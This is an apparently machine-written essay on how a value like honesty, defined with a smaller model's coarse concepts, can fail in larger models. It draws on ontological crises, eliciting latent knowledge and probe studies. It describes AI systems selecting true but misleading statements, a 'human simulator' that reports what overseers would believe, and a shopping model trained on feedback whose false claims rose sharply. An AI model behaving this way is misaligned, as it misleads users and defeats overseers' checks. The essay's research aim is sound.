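| 0.80 | 5.80 | 0.90 | 3.80 |

As long as 2% of true statements are misleading, it makes no difference which row is right. Now suppose a system makes only true statements but selects them for persuasiveness, which raises the misleading share to 60%. The real value, in the top row, falls to −2.0, while the coarse value stays at 0.90. The real value reaches zero when the misleading share is 20%.

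Fairly ordinary selection can produce a rise from 2% to 60%. Suppose persuasiveness follows a bell curve for each kind of statement, and misleading statements are on average two standard deviations more persuasive. To produce this rise, the system only has to keep the most persuasive 0.8% of true statements.

The finer concept doesn't cause this failure by itself, because a system that couldn't tell misleading statements from candid ones would make the same selection if it judged persuasiveness well. A larger model adds to the risk mainly because it is probably better at persuasion. Its finer concepts could help, since it could avoid misleading statements if its value distinguished them from candid ones.

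Some current methods for detecting dishonesty use a coarse concept of it. The probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026) are designed to detect statements that a model believes to be false and to leave out misleading but true ones. Using a language model as the judge may not help. When the models in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) mistook deceptive texts for truthful ones, they often judged by factual correctness rather than the writer's intent.

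### When the old concepts no longer fit

Reorganization creates a different problem. Suppose true statements are worth 0.90 and false ones −1, but the larger model sorts statements into sales talk and small talk, each with half of the true statements and half of the false ones. If sales talk is worth a and small talk is worth b, matching the old value requires

a/2 + b/2 = 0.90 (true statements)

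a/2 + b/2 = −1 (false statements)

No pair of numbers satisfies both, whereas splitting leaves too many values that fit. If the larger model can still work out which statements are true, developers can keep the old value. Otherwise they need a rule for translating it.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a rule for translating an agent's goal into a new ontology, the model the agent uses to describe its environment. In one example, an agent has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new ontology may not refer to atoms at all, which would leave its goal undefined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

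De Blanc translates each new state s into the old ontology with a map φ (phi) and uses the old value U there, so s is worth U(φ(s)). If the translation is uncertain, the new state's value is an average over several old states. To find φ, he also fits a map in the other direction and adjusts both so that each ontology can stand in for the other. Translating a state, predicting the effect of an action and translating back should give about the same result as predicting it directly. The two ontologies should also give matching predictions of what the agent will observe.

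He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then learns that there are five positions. The best of ten runs matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one and split the new middle position about equally between the old second and third positions. The right-hand end kept its value of 1 and the other positions were worth 0, as most people would expect. A goal of standing in the old second position would have given a less clear-cut result, with the new second position worth 1 and the middle one about 0.5.

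This method always produces an answer, but the answer may not be what people want. If φ translates both candid and misleading statements as "true", both are worth 0.90, which is the wrong row of the table. If misleading statements affect listeners in much the same way as false ones, φ may translate them partly as "false", which would lower their value. But φ depends only on how well the ontologies predict each other, so it would be a coincidence if the result matched what people care about.

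De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. He also considers defining goals only in terms of the agent's observations, such as a reward signal, because these stay the same when the ontology changes. He finds this unsatisfactory because the agent may manipulate the signal instead of changing the world.

### Values that depend on things nobody observes

John Wentworth makes a related argument in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People care about things they infer, which he calls latent variables, such as whether a stranger is happy, and not about the light that reaches their eyes. A latent variable is part of a person's model of the world and may not correspond to anything in another model or in reality. For example, a person may want ghosts to be happy, but if there are no ghosts, an AI that tries to help has nothing to act on.

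In another example, an AI learns someone's values by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. In some of these worlds, a genocide is happening in a distant country. The person ranks those worlds low only if the pictures include evidence of it, such as a news report on mass graves. The AI may conclude that the person wants genocides to stay out of the news. As in the example of misleading statements, the coarse concept ("worlds that look good in pictures") includes cases the person would value very differently, and selecting for it can favor the bad ones.

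Wentworth doesn't offer a complete solution. He wants a way to determine which latent variables correspond to something in the world, and to what. Some clearly do, since even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that trees resemble one another and that examining one helps predict others.

A more hopeful view, called the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that capable models converge on the concepts people use because those concepts are useful for prediction. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out that children learn new words from a handful of examples, that neural networks contain many concepts people recognize, and that researchers can often merge parts of different networks. They also prove conditions under which one agent's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's.

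In Wentworth and Lorell's setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable must satisfy mediation, which means that once its value is known, one observation gives no further information about the other. Alice's latent variable is natural if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that either observation alone is enough to determine it. Temperature satisfies both conditions for two distant parts of a gas in equilibrium. Either part is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, one part gives no further information about the other.

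Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural. In terms of partitions, Bob may then split Alice's concept into finer ones, but any two cases he groups together must also be together for Alice. The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

A natural concept is therefore safe from reorganization, but a value attached to it can still be under-specified. Even if "true statement" translated perfectly into a larger model's concepts, the translation would not determine how to value true statements that mislead. The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the observations in question, but larger models generally predict better than smaller ones.

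Natural latent variables don't always exist, either. The statement about the fund is misleading because of something it leaves out, so a single sentence may not reveal whether the speaker is being candid. In that case, redundancy fails for single sentences, though a speaker's general honesty might show in any large enough sample of what they say. It is hard to tell how far the theory applies to concepts like these. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes the literature on natural latent variables for having too few worked examples and connecting them only loosely to the mathematics.

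Larger models agreed with people about emotion and animacy no better than smaller ones did, so the evidence that models converge on human concepts is also weakest for some of the concepts that matter most to values.

### Several rules that fit the same past cases

Stuart Armstrong calls this problem model splintering. One of his examples is a robot that sorts red cubes from blue eggs. The person who trains it looks only at color, but the robot also detects shape and texture. In training, every red object is a smooth cube and every blue one is a furry egg, so a rule based on color, shape or texture alone fits all the examples. The rules give different results for a furry red cube.

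Armstrong says a value has splintered when several natural ways of extending it to a finer model give different answers. De Blanc's method would select one of these extensions. Armstrong instead treats the disagreement as a warning that the system should ask people what they want or act more cautiously until it knows.

This works well for new kinds of cases, such as the furry red cube, but less well for misleading statements, which were already among the old cases. Armstrong's basic definition requires an extended value to match the old one on every old case, so every extension gives misleading statements a value of 0.90 and the extensions don't disagree. He also allows extensions that match only approximately. The true values of 1 and −4 differ from the coarse value by 0.1 in 98% of cases and by 4.9 in the other 2%, so whether they count as an approximate match depends on how much error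 the designer allows.

People also refine coarse values as they learn, and have done so without society collapsing. Armstrong's example is honor, which once seemed a single thing and has since separated into reputation, integrity, chastity, vengeance and more. In his view, people decide which of these to keep valuing rather than discover the answer in the old concept. This is some reason for optimism, because a value doesn't need to cover every future distinction in advance.

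However, people aren't limited to the old rule. Someone who has been taught to tell the truth and is then misled by a true statement can resent it, complain and change the rule. A system that maximizes a fixed score has no way to revise that score unless developers build one in. It may also select very strongly for misleading statements before anyone complains.

### Knowing what people meant

A larger model may also understand better than a smaller one what people meant. If developers tell it in words to be honest, it may realize that this rules out misleading statements, since many people have written about this. The example of a single number for "true" then no longer applies, because the instruction gives the model access to a finer concept. The number better describes a reward model or a probe, which scores outputs without giving reasons.

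Even so, a model can know what people meant without having learned in training to act on it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show. If a thief puts a fake image in front of the camera, the predictor may represent the theft internally while correctly forecasting that the video will look fine. Developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, but they can check its answers only in cases simple enough for people to judge.

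At least two reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator" finds the relevant facts in the predictor and puts them into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The two give identical answers whenever people judge correctly, but when the camera has been fooled, only the direct translator reports the theft. If the training data contains human mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better than the direct translator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

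Christiano and colleagues call the central difficulty ontology identification, or finding out how the predictor's concepts correspond to people's. For instance, people might think of the diamond as "in the vault", while the predictor records what is at every point in space. That translation is simple, but others could be much harder. The predictor might forecast social trends using principles that don't involve individual people, or use concepts that no person would recognize as concepts.

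They consider several ways to make training favor the direct translator, and find a possible counterexample to each:

- **Penalize complicated reporters.** The human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, so it may be the more complicated one. But its complexity doesn't depend on the predictor, whereas translation can become more complicated as the predictor grows. With a large enough predictor, the penalty favors the human simulator.
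- **Penalize slow reporters.** Translation can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. But if the training questions are easy for people, simulating their reasoning may be quicker.
- **Penalize reporters that wait for the predicted video.** The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out what happens to the diamond. But if a thief disables the camera before deciding whether to steal, it may be clear what people will believe before it is clear what is true.

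These are worst cases, and Christiano and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training would produce the human simulator. The first counterexample is especially relevant to model size. If a small model replaces the people, simulating its judgments takes the same amount of computation however large the other model is, but translating between the two models may get harder as the difference in size grows. The weak-to-strong experiments are more encouraging on this point, since larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors.

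Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a game to produce a similar ambiguity in real models. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but give the opposite answer to a rival. With allies, the true bit is always the same as the answer the game calls for, so if a probe is trained only on conversations with allies, its training data can't show which of the two it detects.

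In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained to play the game, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the activations contained the true bit, but the labels from allies hadn't specified it as the concept to learn. In two other models, which gave every rival the same answer, the probes trained on allies scored 0.82 and 0.97, so the same ambiguous labels can also produce a probe that tracks the intended concept.

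The game is artificial, and the probe may only read the bit as copied from the prompt. The better probe also had about twice as many training examples. Still, the experiment shows that completely correct labels, and a probe's perfect accuracy on examples similar to those it was trained on, can fail to determine which concept the probe detects.

In a more realistic setting, Liang and colleagues found a gap between the information a model has and what it tells users. They studied an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that helped people shop, before and after training on human feedback that rewarded immediate satisfaction. When the model had information that a product lacked a feature the user wanted, it claimed the product had the feature in 12% of cases before this training and 68% afterward. When it had no information about the feature, it made this claim in 21% of cases before the training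 and 85% afterward.

The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to estimate the model's beliefs. They concluded that it had become less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it. Many of these claims were false or unfounded, so they would violate even the coarse value of truth. But training on human feedback also made misleading true statements more frequent and more harmful. Understanding better what people mean by honesty is therefore not enough to make a model honest if training rewards something else.

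### Tests on moral concepts

Few studies have tested any of this on moral concepts in models of different sizes. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) comes fairly close. It uses probes for six kinds of moral concern from Moral Foundations Theory, a theory in psychology: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each probe learned to separate sentences about one concern from similar neutral sentences.

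The average cosine similarity between the six directions was 0.26 in an OLMo-2 model with 1 billion parameters and 0.24 in one with 7 billion, at similar depths. The directions were related but clearly distinct at both sizes, which is some evidence that the broad relations among moral concepts stay the same as models grow. However, each probe had only 32 pairs of training sentences. The study also did not divide the six concepts any further, so care could have split into many finer concepts without changing these numbers.

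Reblitz-Richardson also grouped the larger model's activations on moral sentences without using the labels. The groups hardly matched the six concerns, scoring at best 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The model's most prominent groups may therefore divide the sentences differently from psychologists' categories, although the groups were not clearly separated from each other. Reblitz-Richardson ran this test only on the 7-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't show whether the smaller one grouped the sentences differently.

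The study also included dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. Scoring care and authority separately doesn't determine what to do when they conflict. In both models, the directions for the two concerns in a dilemma explained only a small part of the dilemma's own direction, about 9% in the larger model. The models might have separate concepts for particular conflicts, but Reblitz-Richardson thinks much of the unexplained part reflects differences in writing style between the dilemmas and the simpler sentences.

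Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined how models represent distinctions within broad moral concepts. They studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and used sparse autoencoders on some of them. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, different dictionary entries for care responded to physical suffering and to emotional distress. A value defined only on care could therefore be under-specified in a model of this size. The study doesn't show whether larger models make more such distinctions, because it did not trace the entries across model sizes.

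Model size also wasn't the main influence on how clearly the models separated the broad concepts. Among the models not yet trained as assistants, Qwen2.5 7B best separated moral text from text about social conventions. Assistant training weakened this separation for all five concerns in Qwen2.5 7B but strengthened it for care in Llama 3.1 8B. A developer may therefore need to check a value again after further training, even if the model's size hasn't changed.

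No published study seems to have defined a value with a small model's concepts, given it to a larger model and measured what happened to the finer cases. There is therefore no estimate of how often the failure in the worked example would occur.

### Refitting the value for each model

One safeguard is to train a new probe or reward model on the old labels for each larger model. This helps if the larger model represents the same concept in a different direction. It can also help if the larger model organizes its concepts differently, as long as the new probe can recover the old categories from the larger model's activations.

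Refitting adds no information about finer cases. If the labels record only whether statements are true, the new probe will either fail to distinguish misleading statements, as the old one did, or assign them a value that nobody chose.

This problem can also make a model seem to have changed when it hasn't. Jayabahu gave the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model 14 differently worded instructions for the game and trained a new probe for each, using only conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the new probes' AUROC ranged from 0.08 to 1.00. One probe, trained with a different instruction and then left unchanged, scored between 0.88 and 1.00 on the same conversations. In the most extreme case, the new probe scored 0.08 and the unchanged one 0.99, although both were perfect on allies.

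Developers should therefore compare a refitted probe with the old one and investigate the inputs on which they disagree. Comparing probes between models of different sizes requires a map between the models' activations, and errors in that map will cause some of the disagreements.

### Labeling the finer cases

Labels for the finer cases address under-specification. If misleading statements make up 2% of the total and people rate them at −4, the coarse average of 0.90 implies that candid ones are worth (0.90 + 0.08)/0.98 = 1. In general, n finer cells require n − 1 such measurements.

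The larger model can greatly reduce the number of statements people need to score. If people's scores for misleading statements have a standard deviation of 2, developers need scores for about 62 misleading statements to estimate the average to within 0.5 with 95% confidence. A random sample would need about 3,100 true statements to include that many. If the larger model can already pick out misleading statements reliably, people need to score only slightly more than 62.

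Someone still has to decide which distinctions to label. Twenty yes-or-no distinctions can divide a concept into about a million cells, most of which won't matter. People also disagree about the labels. When Liang and colleagues asked people to identify forms of "bullshit", such as misleading statements, agreement was only 0.03–0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model used as a judge matched the majority in 70–90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of people agreed. Labels are therefore most useful for clear cases, and for the others developers may have to record the disagreement instead of averaging people's scores.

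In a discussion of *implications of automated ontology identification*, one writer argues that if a model worked out the finer values from a small set of factual labels, the information about people's values would have to come from somewhere else. It might come from the model's earlier training, which includes a great deal of writing about values, but developers would still have to check that the model had used the right part of it.

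### Flagging what only the larger model separates

Developers could also look for inputs that the larger model distinguishes and the smaller one doesn't, and ask people about those. They should also include inputs that the smaller model distinguishes and the larger one groups together, to detect reorganization. This method applies Armstrong's idea and can reveal distinctions that nobody thought to label.

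The main difficulty is the number of flags, because a larger model probably separates many inputs by wording, topic or style, and hardly any of these differences affect the inputs' value. If researchers use sparse autoencoders to find the distinctions, some will also be artifacts of the dictionary the autoencoder learns.

A more selective method would flag a distinction only when optimization changes how often each side of it occurs. In the worked example, the rise in misleading statements from 2% to 60% would be easy to detect. About 12 of 20 sampled statements would be misleading after optimization, whereas the chance of finding three or more beforehand would be less than 1%. Developers would need a classifier or a person who can recognize misleading statements, but they wouldn't need to know in advance how bad these are.

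Until people have answered, the system could act cautiously by choosing the option with the best worst-case value. Suppose the designers know only that each kind of true statement is worth between −5 and 5 and that the average is 0.90 when 2% of the statements are misleading. With 60% misleading statements, the value could be as low as −2.6. With none, it could fall to 0.82, because misleading statements might be the more valuable kind. The most cautious choice is to keep exactly 2%, which guarantees 0.90. This would prevent the failure in the example, but it would also preserve the original misleading statements until people scored them.
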